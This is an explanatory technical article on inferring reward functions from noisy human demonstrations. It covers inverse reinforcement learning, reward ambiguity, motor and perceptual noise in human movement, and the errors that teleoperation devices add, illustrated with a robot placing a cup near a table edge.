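# Noise in Human Demonstrations and Its Effect on Learned Reward Functions

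## What is reward learning from demonstrations, and what counts as noise?

Reward learning from demonstrations is a group of machine learning methods that infer what a person wants from recordings of that person performing a task. The best-known version is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which control engineers call inverse optimal control. IRL searches for a reward function, meaning a rule that scores states and actions, that would explain the recorded behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem and three algorithms for solving it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists later applications, including a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres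 from an expert pilot, and the prediction of taxi routes.

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but human behaviour usually is not. Hands shake, people misjudge distances, and sensors record positions slightly wrong. An algorithm that treats these errors in the recording as intentional can infer the wrong reward.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

Suppose a person (the operator) uses a hand controller to steer a robot arm holding a full cup. The operator wants to set the cup down close enough to the edge of a table that someone in a chair can reach it, but not so close that it falls.

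The state is the information about the present that matters for what happens next. Here it includes the arm's joint angles and speeds and the position of the cup. An action is the command that the operator sends at one moment, for example a gripper velocity. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Adding these numbers over a whole movement gives the return:

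G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features. For the cup, the features might be its distance from the target spot, its closeness to the edge and the effort of the movement, each with a negative weight. The ratio between the weights expresses how much risk of a fall the operator accepts to have the cup within easy reach. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) uses a similar case, in which a robot carrying coffee has to learn whether its user minds the cup passing over a laptop or a table.

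In Arora and Doshi's formal definition, the learner receives a set of demonstrated trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and a description of the environment that omits the reward. It must find the reward function that best explains the trajectories. The definition also assumes that the learner observes every trajectory perfectly. The classical problem therefore assumes both optimal behaviour and perfect records, and a real demonstration of the cup task violates both assumptions.

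### Why learn a reward instead of copying the actions?

The simpler alternative is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy directly to the recorded pairs of states and actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the approaches using a robot that must cross a city quickly. A copied policy might include turning right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at intersections the expert never visited. A learned reward might instead favour roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, a preference the robot can apply anywhere. Likewise, if someone moves the table 20 cm, a copied arm movement may release the cup in mid-air, while a preference for placing it near the spot and away from the edge still applies. A robot with a different body can also use the learned reward, even though the expert's movements might suit it poorly.

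Copying the operator's actions is less exposed to some errors than IRL because it needs no theory of why the operator acted. If the fit minimises squared error, the copied action in each state approaches the average of the demonstrated actions, so hand tremor that averages zero cancels out. An IRL method has to account for every deviation, and it may learn too small a penalty for being near the edge if the operator wobbles towards it.

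Copying is worse than reward learning in other respects. Small mistakes by the copied policy carry the arm into states that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger mistakes. Gammelli and colleagues describe this problem, called covariate shift, as one of the main obstacles to relying on cloned policies. A robot with a reward function can make a new plan from an unfamiliar state, provided that the reward function is correct for that state. Copying also reproduces any habitual overshoot, because the method doesn't distinguish what the operator did from what the operator intended.

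### The ambiguity that perfect data would leave

Even flawless demonstrations do not completely determine the reward. This reward ambiguity is distinct from noise because more precise demonstrators and better sensors do not reduce it.

Many rewards can fit the same demonstration, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. The simplest example is a constant reward. If every step scores zero, every policy is optimal, so the zero reward fits any demonstration. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones.

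Adding a constant c to an existing reward is similarly undetectable in a task that never ends, because it raises the return of every policy by c/(1 − γ) and preserves their ranking. If the task stops once the cup is down, the constant does matter, because a positive one rewards the operator for taking longer. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also preserves the ranking, so a learner that observes only optimal behaviour cannot tell a person who cares mildly about everything from one who cares intensely about everything in the same proportions.

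Potential shaping is less obvious. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a trajectory, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so if Φ is bounded, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the task began and not on the operator's actions.

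For the cup, let Φ be minus the distance to the target in centimetres, with γ = 0.9. Moving from 30 cm to 20 cm earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−20) + 30 = 12. Moving back earns −7, or −6.3 after discounting, so the round trip earns 5.7. Holding still at 30 cm for two steps earns 3 + 2.7, also 5.7. The shaped reward appears to strongly favour being close to the target, but the optimal behaviour is the same as under the original reward.

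Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy in this way, and that any transformation other than shaping and positive rescaling may change it without further assumptions about the environment. The ambiguity remains when positions and forces are continuous. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends earlier results to continuous spaces, for a version of IRL in which the demonstrator trades reward against randomness of action. Data from one fixed environment determine the reward only up to potential shaping and changes on events of probability zero.

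Much of this ambiguity is harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider ambiguity harmless in an application if all the rewards compatible with the data lead to the same result. Most sources of data meet this criterion when the aim is an optimal policy in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng (2004) had already shown in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm can come close to the expert's performance without recovering the expert's reward.

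A reward learned in one environment may be wrong in another, even if it fits all the demonstrations. Suppose that a cup released at a certain point on a table falls one time in ten. A reward of +1 for standing and −9 for falling averages zero there, as does a reward of zero for both outcomes, so no demonstration on that table can distinguish them. On a wet table where the cup falls half the time, the averages are −4 and 0. Skalse and colleagues proved a general form of this result. If the reward may depend on the resulting state, then wherever the dynamics change, the learned reward can have any expected value and still fit the original data. A reward therefore transfers well only if the learner's other assumptions, such as a short list of sensible features, rule out rewards that fit the original data but give the wrong values in the new environment.

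The feasible reward set contains all reward functions compatible with the demonstrations under stated assumptions. Because of ambiguity, this set is large even when the data are perfect. Noise is a separate problem because it can shift the set so that it no longer contains the person's true reward. Comparing the learned and true rewards number by number confuses the two problems, since equivalent rewards can have very different numbers. Arora and Doshi prefer to compare the values of the expert's policy and the learned policy, both scored with the true reward. This requires knowing the true reward, so it works in controlled tests but not in the field.

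### Five kinds of error, and what repetition does to them

Averaging reduces random errors but not an error that is the same every time. If n independent errors have mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average has standard deviation σ/√n, so 100 demonstrations reduce the scatter tenfold. The errors in a demonstration fall into five kinds, which respond differently to repetition.

| Kind of error | Example in the cup task | Do more repetitions remove it? |
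|---|---|---|
| Execution noise | The cup lands 1 cm left of where the operator aimed | From the average movement, yes, if the errors centre on zero |
| Perceptual noise | The operator misjudges the gap between cup and edge | Only where the operator's response is proportional to what they perceive |
| Measurement error | The camera logs the cup 5 mm from its true position | Random errors in recorded actions, yes; errors in recorded states and fixed offsets, no |
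| Systematic bias | The operator always underestimates the arm's inertia and overshoots | No |
| Differences between operators | One person carries the cup high and slowly, another low and fast | No; adding people gives an average of styles |

Execution noise arises when a person acts and perceptual noise when they sense, but the two are easy to confuse in a recording. *Human-Variability-Respecting Optimal Control for Physical Human-Machine Interaction* (2024) models a person and a machine sharing control, with separate random terms for the two kinds of noise. Part of the execution noise grows with the size of the person's command, and part of the perceptual noise grows with the speed of the movement.

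Averaging out execution noise requires separate attempts, because errors within one movement are correlated and sampling it more often adds little. *Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* (2026) draws on motor control research to describe the noise of people steering robots as slow drift, larger errors in larger movements, and short bursts of correction near the end. More attempts give a better estimate of the average path, but they don't reduce the scatter around it. If an operator aims exactly at a spot and misses with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the average squared miss settles at 1 cm² however many attempts are recorded. A learner that scores squared misses can mistake this scatter for the operator's tolerance of missing, unless it accounts for the scatter.

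Perceptual noise makes the link between states and actions less consistent. For example, an operator might brake whenever the cup seems to be within 5 cm of the edge. Because the operator's judgement of distance varies, the recording shows braking at 7 cm on some attempts and no braking at 4 cm on others. Averaging a thousand attempts shows very accurately how the operator responds at each distance, but this average changes gradually with distance, even though the operator's rule has a sharp threshold.

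*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) found that measurement error can also have a lasting effect on policies trained to copy demonstrations. In its experiments, the demonstrator saw an object's true position, but the recording stored a reading with added noise of standard deviation s. Policies trained on these recordings learned to rely partly on a second estimate, the anchor, which comes from the robot's own state. Their response to the reading shrank to a fraction V/(V + s²) of its normal strength, where V is the variance of the anchor's error. With 12 mm of noise, the policies kept 23% of their sensitivity, which matches the formula for an anchor error of about 6.5 mm. The anchor error estimated from the demonstrations was about 30 mm, which would predict 86%, so the size of the effect was hard to predict from the data alone. The formula does not depend on the number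 of demonstrations, so more recordings from the same sensor would not be expected to restore the response. The experiments tested only copied policies, but an IRL method that uses the same recordings starts from the same mismatch between what the person saw and what was recorded.

Recorded demonstrations often mix measurement error with the person's own variation. *ScrewMimic* (2024), which presents a system that learns two-handed movements from video, tested robustness using five demonstrations of opening a bottle in one fixed pose. The trajectories differed both because the movements differed and because the software that detects hand poses made errors, and it is not possible to separate these two causes using the trajectories alone.

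Collecting more data cannot reduce the error below the size of the systematic bias. With a constant overshoot of 1 cm and random scatter of 2 cm, the typical error of the average (its root mean square) is 1.4 cm after four attempts and 1.02 cm after a hundred. The apparent uncertainty keeps shrinking, so the learner becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Losey and O'Malley model a person's correction as the intended correction plus noise centred on zero. They accept that real feedback may be biased and test that case in simulation. Bias can also come from the plan, even when the execution is skilled. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) gives the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poor route.

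People also differ from one another, and the differences depend on conditions. Three operators tested *Auto-HSI* (2026), a system for steering a swarm of robots with gestures. On one task they needed 150, 210 and 125 seconds. After the researchers added noise to the robots' wheel speeds, the same operators needed 270, 400 and 720 seconds, so the fastest became the slowest. Three people are too few to determine how common such reversals are, and we can't tell from completion times whether the operators wanted different things. Still, pooling demonstrations from different operators can cause errors that more data won't fix. If half of the operators carry the cup to the left of a laptop and half to the right, the average path goes over the laptop.

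Repetition also has a practical limit. As *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes, one often cannot simply throw away poor demonstrations and record them again.

### Why exact optimality fails in a continuous space

When a person chooses among a few buttons, it can be reasonable to assume they act optimally, because a slightly unsteady finger still presses the right button most of the time. But when the action is a position, speed or force, even slight unsteadiness changes the action itself.

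Suppose a state has one best action a*, and the operator produces a = a* + ε, where the error ε follows a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve. Probability under such a distribution is area under a curve, and a single point has no area, so the probability that ε is exactly zero is zero, however skilled the operator. If ε follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 mm, the hand comes within 1 mm of its aim about 16% of the time and within 0.1 mm about 1.6% of the time. The probability of coming within 1 mm on 50 independent steps in a row is about 10⁻⁴⁰.

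If demonstrators are assumed to be exactly optimal, a reward function that singles out one best action assigns probability zero to practically every human demonstration. The data would rule out every such reward, including the true one. This leaves only rewards that make all the demonstrated actions equally good, and the constant reward is always among them. Gammelli and colleagues describe the same failure in Abbeel and Ng's method. When the expert is suboptimal, there may be no reward weights under which the expert beats every alternative, and the algorithm may return weights of zero.

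The learner therefore needs to allow for error, and how much it allows is an assumption about people. Suppose the operator sets the cup down 1 cm from the edge. If the learner assumes a perfectly steady hand, it infers that the operator wanted the cup there. If it assumes scatter of 3 cm, the operator may have aimed for a spot 4 cm from the edge and missed. The recording is the same in both cases, but the learner interprets it using a different behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their behaviour. No method can infer a reward from behaviour without such a model. Exact optimality is also a behavioural model, but human movement in a continuous space almost never fits it.

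## Why can people not move exactly as they intend?

To set a cup down near the edge of a table, a person has to see the edge, plan the movement, and contract the right muscles by the right amount. Each stage adds error. *The Effect of Sensory Uncertainty Due to Amblyopia (Lazy Eye)* lists the corresponding sources of variability in reaching movements: uncertainty about where the target is, noise in converting sensory signals into a motor command, and noise in converting the command into muscle action. Motor control researchers call the second planning noise and the third execution noise. A recorded path combines the two, and if the person uses a hand controller, the device adds its own errors.

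### From the eye to the muscle

The centre of the retina resolves much finer detail than its edges, so people locate an object less precisely the further it lies from where they are looking. Todorov (2005) reports in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation Methods Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* that the standard deviation of this error is roughly proportional to the distance from the point of gaze. People also judge a target's position by sight more precisely from side to side than in depth, whereas proprioception, the sense of where one's own limbs are, is more precise in depth than from side to side.

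In experiments, people's errors in judging an object's position shrink as they look for longer but quickly level off, and they level off at a higher value for objects further from the gaze. If all visual errors were independent from moment to moment, a person who looked to one side of a stationary cup for long enough would eventually know exactly where it was. Todorov's model accounts for the plateau with a separate internal noise that acts on the brain's estimate of the state.

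Planning adds both systematic and random errors. The brain may convert a target's location into the wrong command, so that repeated movements centre on the wrong place. According to van Beers (2009), this often happens when people cannot see their hand, perhaps because the arm's complicated mechanics and many muscles make it hard to generate accurate commands. Time pressure also causes planning errors. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* models planning as a decision with limited resources. In this model, a person picks an aim point within the permitted reaction time, and execution noise then scatters the movement around it.

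Some planning noise also carries over from one movement to the next. *Posture dependent factors influence movement variability when reaching to nearby virtual objects* describes evidence that the random effects of planning noise accumulate gradually, which may help people learn by making them try slightly different commands. Consecutive demonstrations are therefore not fully independent, so averaging them removes less of the scatter than averaging independent ones would.

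Finally, the muscles don't produce exactly the force that the command specifies. Todorov points out that an arm resting on a table stays still, while a moving arm often misses its target. When people press against a fixed object, the standard deviation of the force they produce rises roughly linearly with the average force. This is the main evidence for signal-dependent noise, which is execution noise whose standard deviation grows with the size of the motor command.

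### The equations for signal-dependent noise

Todorov describes a movement in short time steps, with one equation for what happens to the body and another for what the person senses:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + ξₜ + Σᵢ εₜⁱ Cᵢ uₜ

yₜ = H xₜ + ωₜ + Σᵢ δₜⁱ Dᵢ xₜ

Here xₜ is the state (for example, the position and speed of the hand and the point of gaze), uₜ is the motor command, and yₜ is the sensory signal. The matrix A describes how the state would change without a command, B describes the effect of the command, and H selects the parts of the state that the person can sense. The terms ξₜ and ωₜ are noise whose typical size stays the same whatever the person does.

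The sums contain the signal-dependent noise. Each εₜⁱ and δₜⁱ is an independent random number from a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. In the state equation, the matrices Cᵢ multiply the command, so doubling the command doubles the standard deviation of this part of the error. If the standard deviation is 10% of the command, for example, it is 5 cm/s for a push meant to add 50 cm/s to the hand's speed and 1 cm/s for a push meant to add 10 cm/s. In the sensory equation, the matrices Dᵢ multiply the state, so perception is noisier when, for instance, the target is far from the point of gaze.

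### Why faster movements miss by more

A simplified case shows how these equations produce a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Treat the hand as a mass that has to travel a distance A in a time T, without friction and without corrections on the way. The force it needs is proportional to A/T², so halving the time takes four times the force. An error in the force at time t changes the hand's speed, and the wrong speed then carries the hand off course for the remaining time, T − t. If the errors at different moments are independent and proportional to the command, their contributions to the variance of the final position add up:

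variance ∝ Σₜ uₜ² (T − t)² ∝ (A/T²)² × T³ = A²/T.

The standard deviation of the final position is therefore proportional to A/√T. Moving twice as far doubles the scatter, and taking twice as long reduces it by 29%. If the noise had a constant size instead, the variance would grow as T³. Taking twice as long would then make the scatter 2.8 times larger, and the fastest possible movement would be the most accurate.

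Fitts's law describes the trade-off that experimenters measure when people reach for targets. It gives the movement duration MD as

MD = a + b log₂(2A/W),

where A is the distance, W is the width of the target, and a and b are constants fitted to each person. The logarithm is called the index of difficulty. Al Borno, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling*, cite an experiment in which 46 people used a mouse to reach targets on a screen. Its data gave values of a between about 0.005 and 0.52 seconds and values of b between about 0.04 and 0.20 seconds.

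Suppose an operator with a = 0.2 s and b = 0.15 s has to move a cup 32 cm to a spot 4 cm wide. The index of difficulty is log₂(64/4) = 4, so the movement takes 0.2 + 0.15 × 4 = 0.8 seconds. If the spot is only 2 cm wide, the index is 5 and the movement takes 0.95 seconds. Moving the cup 64 cm to a spot 8 cm wide takes 0.8 seconds again, because the index depends only on the ratio of distance to width.

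The frictionless mass model correctly predicts the direction of this trade-off but not its mathematical form. To keep scatter in proportion to the target's width, T would have to grow as (A/W)² rather than logarithmically. Al Borno and colleagues note that earlier models of the arm derived Fitts's law from signal-dependent noise, and they accept that such noise is a sufficient explanation to a first approximation.

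Noise does not grow with speed in every task. In *Neuromotor Noise, Error Tolerance and Velocity-Dependent Costs in Skilled Performance*, Sternad, Abe and colleagues (2011) had people swing a lever to throw a virtual ball, tethered to a post, at a target on the post's far side. Many combinations of release angle and speed hit the target. Throws were no more variable at higher speeds, probably because the set of successful combinations shaped how they varied. A noise coefficient measured in simple reaching may therefore be wrong for a task that people can complete in many ways.

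### How much of the error comes from planning?

Motor control researchers disagree about how much of the variability in movement is already present in the plan. *The role of execution noise in movement variability* (2004) argues that much of it arises later, when the muscles carry out the plan. Planning noise could not explain the pattern of errors in its reaching experiments, but execution noise could if it included a part that grows with the size of the command, a part that does not, and random variation in how long the command lasts. The paper concludes that execution noise generally accounts for "at least a large proportion" of movement variability, but gives no percentage.

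Brain recordings suggest that planning accounts for a large share of the variability in movement. Al Borno and colleagues cite work by Churchland and colleagues that attributed nearly half of the variability in a highly practised movement to variation in brain activity while the movement was being prepared. *The 9th annual computational and systems neuroscience (cosyne) meeting*, a conference report, describes a study by Kris Chaisanguanthum and colleagues that found two kinds of variation in arm movements. A slow drift over minutes made up 20–40% of the variance, and activity in two motor areas predicted it well. Faster variation from one movement to the next seemed largely independent of that activity, so execution noise could account for much of it.

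Other experiments trace the errors to the senses. *A sensory source for motor variation* studied primates' eyes following a moving target and attributed nearly 92% of the variance in their movements to errors in estimating the target's motion. That figure is unlikely to apply to a person lifting a cup, since an eye carries no load. In reaching, however, *Interacting noise sources shape patterns of arm movement variability in three-dimensional space* found that the endpoints scattered mostly in depth, where vision is least precise, and not along the direction of movement. Errors in visual planning would produce this pattern. For saccades, the rapid jumps of the eye, *The sources of variability in saccadic eye movements* (van Beers, 2007) concluded that sensing, planning and execution all contribute to the variability.

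Planning errors can also be separated from execution errors by how each develops during a movement. Osu, Morishige and colleagues (2015), in *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory*, reasoned that if a plan runs slightly early or late, the hand is out of place by an amount proportional to its current speed, so the error disappears when the hand stops. Noise in the motor command accumulates, because each unintended push affects every later position. In practised, nearly straight reaches, accumulating noise explained most of the scatter across the path, but it took both kinds of error to explain the scatter along it. The method uses the average movement in place of a desired trajectory, which it assumes the brain holds.

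Al Borno and colleagues made the strongest case for planning with a simulation that had no execution noise. They simulated an arm with 47 muscles and used a search algorithm to find muscle commands that would bring the hand to targets 15 cm away. The algorithm sampled commands at random from a very large space, so it often found a slower movement than the best one available. Movement durations still followed Fitts's law closely (R² = 0.974) and varied more for small targets, as people's do. They proposed that good plans are harder to find for small targets because many fast movements that would hit a larger target miss a small one.

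In the simulation, Al Borno and colleagues attributed 65% of the extra time for the smallest target to planning variability and the rest to the mechanics of the arm. The simulation had no execution noise, so it shows that Fitts's law can arise without it, but not how much planning variability and execution noise each contribute in a person. They also recorded brain activity in a monkey reaching for targets of two sizes. Planning accounted for nearly 60% of the variability in duration for the small targets. From this they estimated that planning could explain more than 75% of the 200 ms difference between reaches to small and large targets. The estimate is rough because it compares 60% of a standard deviation (258 ms) with a difference between averages. They acknowledge that the link between brain activity and Fitts's law is a correlation.

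In *Force variability is mostly not motor noise*, Nagamori, Laine and colleagues (2021) found in simulations that muscle noise was too small to account for most of the variability in the force people produce. They simulated the 200 or so motor units of a shin muscle, each unit being one nerve cell and the muscle fibres it controls. Muscle noise is usually explained by nerve impulses arriving irregularly and each causing a separate twitch. At stronger commands, however, the simulated twitches merged into a steady pull, so the noise did not keep growing with force. Nagamori and colleagues attribute the rest of the variability to how the nervous system controls force, including feedback through vision and the spinal cord.

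Even if the muscles are not the main source of the variability, Todorov's equation may still describe its size correctly, because measurements show that people's force becomes more variable as it increases. But if much of the variability comes from feedback, it will change with what the operator can see and feel, so a noise level measured with one display and controller may be wrong for another.

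No single percentage settles the dispute, because the studies measured different things, including endpoints, durations, forces and eye movements. However, the evidence counts against execution noise being the only source. A model with only command-dependent noise would not predict the slow drift between attempts, and Al Borno and colleagues point out that it also does not predict the more variable durations of reaches to small targets.

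### Pilots, the remnant and the optimal control model

Engineers who studied pilots in the 1960s used a standard experiment in which a person watches an error on a display and moves a stick to cancel it. A linear model predicts the stick movements from the displayed error, using a gain (how strongly the person responds), a delay and the sluggishness of the muscles. The part of the movement that the model can't predict is called the remnant. Its sources include errors in observing the display, motor noise, irregular sampling of the display and changes in the person's behaviour over time, according to *Relating Eye Activity Measures to Human Controller Remnant Characteristics* (Popovici, Zaal and colleagues, 2016). The remnant can therefore include deliberate changes of strategy as well as noise.

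Levison, Baron and Kleinman proposed in 1969 that most of the remnant could be represented as noise added to what the person perceives. In the form that Popovici and colleagues use, its power at frequency ω, divided by the variance of the displayed error σ², is

Φ(ω)/σ² = K/(1 + T²ω²).

The constant K sets the overall size of the remnant, which fades at frequencies above about 1/T. The remnant's power is proportional to σ², so doubling the error on the display doubles the remnant's standard deviation. Todorov's sensory equation contains the same kind of proportionality.

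Kleinman, Baron and Levison built this noise into their 1970 optimal control model of the human operator. The model assumes that a trained and motivated operator does nearly as well as human limitations allow. Baron explains its parts in *A Brief Overview of the Theory and Application of the Optimal Control Model*. The model first adds observation noise to the displayed quantities and delays them to represent the time the person takes to process them. A Kalman filter and a predictor combine this noisy, outdated information with knowledge of how the vehicle behaves to produce the best estimate of its present state. The model multiplies that estimate by gains chosen to minimise a cost function, typically a mix of tracking error and control effort. Motor noise then corrupts the resulting command, and a final filter smooths it because people cannot change their output arbitrarily fast.

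Davidson and Schmidt (1992), in *Modified Optimal Control Pilot Model for Computer-Aided Design and Analysis*, give typical values from tracking experiments. The delay is 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Leaving out the threshold below which a person notices nothing, the noise intensities are

V_y = π ρ_y σ_y² / f and V_u = π ρ_u σ_u².

Here σ_y² is the variance of an observed quantity, σ_u² is the variance of the command, and f is the fraction of attention the person gives to the observed quantity. The observation noise ratio ρ_y is about 0.01 (−20 decibels), and the motor noise ratio ρ_u is about 0.003 (−25 decibels). These ratios measure noise power per unit of frequency. Up to 10 radians per second, a range that covers most of a pilot's control activity, they correspond to noise variances of about 10% of the observed quantity's variance and 3% of the command's.

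Baron notes that motor noise is insignificant compared with observation noise in many applications, but it can matter when a task demands very precise control. Setting a cup down near an edge is arguably such a task, so the ratios from tracking experiments may understate the importance of motor noise there.

In the model, the intensity of observation noise is inversely proportional to f, the fraction of attention given to a display. An operator who divides attention equally between four displays has f = 1/4 for each, so the noise intensity is four times as large as it would be with full attention. Baron reports an experiment in which people controlled four independent systems, looking directly at one display and following the others with peripheral vision. Their total error score was 1.7 when they did the tasks one at a time and 4.1 when they did them together, close to the model's prediction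 of 4.2. Predictions for individual displays were less accurate. For the display people looked at directly, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.27, while the model predicted 0.49.

Adding a task made the operator's responses less consistent (a larger remnant), weaker (lower gain) and, at high frequencies, later (more lag). A learner could wrongly infer from the weaker responses that a distracted operator cares little about the error.

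Operators may not notice when their control deteriorates. Popovici and colleagues tested three people with an ordinary display and with one that showed the horizon only as a boundary between two textures. On the textured display, all three made larger errors and had a stronger remnant, yet they reported that it was much easier to control. The result is preliminary with so few participants, but it suggests caution about asking operators how reliable their demonstrations were.

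The optimal control model closely matched the measured performance of trained operators in several tracking tasks. It predicts behaviour from a known cost function, but Baron warns that in complex, realistic tasks people may optimise a subjective cost function instead of the one the theorist chose. The model also assumes that the operator perfectly understands how the vehicle behaves, which can cause problems when the operator is still learning.

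### Aiming with one's own errors in mind

A skilled person allows for likely errors when choosing where to aim. Moskowitz, Gale and colleagues (2020), in *Human decision making anticipates future performance in motor learning*, describe a series of experiments that Trommershäuser and colleagues began. Participants pointed rapidly at a reward circle on a touchscreen while a penalty circle partly overlapped it. They shifted their aim away from the centre of the reward circle, sometimes a long way, to a point that was close to the best possible given how much their movements varied. When experimenters altered the visual feedback to make the movements more variable, participants adjusted their aim accordingly.

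The same reasoning applies to the cup. Suppose that an operator loses one point for every centimetre between the cup and the edge of the table, and 100 points if the cup falls. With a perfectly steady hand, the best aim is right at the edge. If the landing position has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the best aim is 1.5 cm from the edge. This distance rises to 2.7 cm for a standard deviation of 1 cm, and to 4.9 cm for 2 cm. The intended position changes with the noise even though the reward function stays the same.

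People also anticipate how their errors will change. In an experiment by Moskowitz and colleagues, eight participants propelled a virtual puck towards a target and could switch permanently to smaller targets worth more points. Their average error fell from 135 mm to 35 mm with practice. A model that included both past and future throws fitted their choices better than models that included only one, which suggests that participants chose targets partly based on the skill they expected to have later. They earned an average of 563 points out of a possible 618, so their choices were good but not optimal.

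Noise can affect which style of movement people choose. In the throwing task, Sternad and colleagues found that people favoured combinations of release angle and speed for which small errors barely changed the result. In one version of the task, many participants did this even though it brought their throws close to the post, which carried a large penalty. They had reason to prefer a speed at which their errors mattered less, but an observer might think the preference was a matter of taste.

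Todorov's equations give this dependence a precise form. If all noise has a constant size, the best rule for turning the estimated state into a command doesn't depend on how much noise there is. With signal-dependent noise it does, because the noise adds a term to the formula in the same place as the penalty on effort, and the best commands become weaker. As an illustration, let a person move a distance d with a single command u, and let the hand travel u(1 + cε), where ε has mean zero and variance one. If the cost is the squared miss plus r times the squared command, its expected value is

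(u − d)² + (c² + r)u²,

which is smallest when u = d/(1 + c² + r).

Noise (c) and aversion to effort (r) affect the choice of command only through the sum c² + r. For a 30 cm movement, a person with 20% noise and no aversion to effort (c = 0.2, r = 0) and a person with no noise and a mild aversion to effort (c = 0, r = 0.04) should both aim for 28.8 cm. Their average movements are identical, so a learner would need to use the scatter as well as the average to tell which of them dislikes effort.

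## What error do controllers, sampling and finite precision add?

A learner has to measure the scatter in a person's movements from a recording, which also contains errors the person did not make. These errors can enter when a device senses the operator's hand, software scales its movement, a network carries the command, a motor controller tracks it, or a computer rounds and stores the result.

### What the device does to a movement

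People who steer robots from a distance (teleoperation) often use a VR controller or a SpaceMouse. With a VR controller, the robot's gripper copies the movement of the operator's hand. A SpaceMouse is a knob that sits on a desk, and the harder the operator pushes the knob, the faster the robot moves.

Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026), in *Static Is Not Enough*, compared the two devices. Their VR software turns hand movement into robot movement using the rule

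aₜ = α(Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁),

where aₜ is the robot's next step, Pₜ is the position of the hand and α is a scaling factor. When the steps are added up, the intermediate positions cancel, which leaves α times the hand's total displacement. A 2 mm slip of the hand therefore displaces the robot by 2α mm, and the error disappears when the hand returns. With velocity control, errors accumulate instead. If the operator unintentionally pushes the knob enough to add 5 mm/s, the robot is 10 mm off course after two seconds, and releasing the knob doesn't bring it back.

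A small α makes the robot less sensitive to hand tremor, but the operator has to move farther. Suppose the hand's error is 5% of the distance it travels. At α = 1, a 30 cm robot movement has an error of 1.5 cm. At α = 0.5, the hand travels 60 cm with an error of 3 cm, which the software scales back to 1.5 cm. Scaling down therefore reduces the effect of tremor of a fixed size, but not of noise that grows in proportion to the movement.

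In the experiment, 25 people controlled a robot arm with both devices. They had up to five attempts at each of four tasks. Two were static tasks, which people can complete in separate, slow movements. The other two were dynamic tasks that required one continuous motion: flipping an object in a pan, and pulling paper from under a bottle without disturbing the bottle. The success rates were as follows:

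| Task | VR controller | SpaceMouse |
|---|---|---|
| First static task | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| Second static task | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 31.2% | 0% |
| Pulling paper from under a bottle | 50.9% | 33.3% |

Only the differences on the dynamic tasks were statistically significant. Participants also finished all four tasks faster with the VR controller and rated its usability at 79.1 out of 100, compared with 40.5 for the SpaceMouse. Zhou and colleagues' explanation for the flipping result is that the VR controller turns a flick of the wrist into a sharp acceleration, while the SpaceMouse smooths it into a uniform motion. But the VR controller's responsiveness also meant that sudden hand movements sometimes pushed the robot to its speed limit.

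Everyone used the VR controller first, so fatigue may have lowered the SpaceMouse results, or practice may have raised them. The study shows which device helped people succeed, but because the researchers did not record trajectories, it does not show how much noise each device adds to a path.

A learner could mistake a device's limits for a user's preference, for instance by inferring that a SpaceMouse user likes to move slowly. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that motions that are awkward to perform with an interface tend to be degraded in the data.

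How much the device matters also depends on who uses it. In *Hand2Robot* (2026), three adults aged 28 to 85 practised for 15 minutes with each device and then recorded 20 demonstrations of a task with a cube. They also did the task by hand, and software converted their hand movements into robot movements. The quality of the controller data, judged by how well robots trained on it performed, varied greatly between the three people, but the quality of the hand data did not. The result is only suggestive because so few people took part, and it compares whole systems for collecting data rather than the devices alone.

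### When the robot does not go where the operator sends it

A robot does not follow commands perfectly. *Mind the Gap* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists latency, friction, gravity, contact with objects and the limited stiffness of the motor controller among the causes. Operators compensate by commanding a different position from the one they want the robot to reach.

When a robot presses a stiff microwave button, for example, the gripper stops at the button's surface, but the operator commands a position beyond it. The motor controller behaves roughly like a spring, so the gap between the two positions produces the force that opens the door. When a robot pressed on a scale, the gap predicted the force closely (R² above 0.95). However, the stiffness of this "spring" differed by 60% sideways and 81% vertically between two arm poses, so the same gap can produce quite different forces.

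A data file may contain the commanded positions, the positions the robot reached, or both. In one set of tests, robots trained to reproduce the reached positions opened the microwave in 0 of 20 attempts, while robots trained to reproduce the commands opened it in 18. Neither record directly shows what the operator wanted. Taken literally, the commands suggest that the operator wanted the gripper inside the button, while the reached positions suggest only a wish to touch it.

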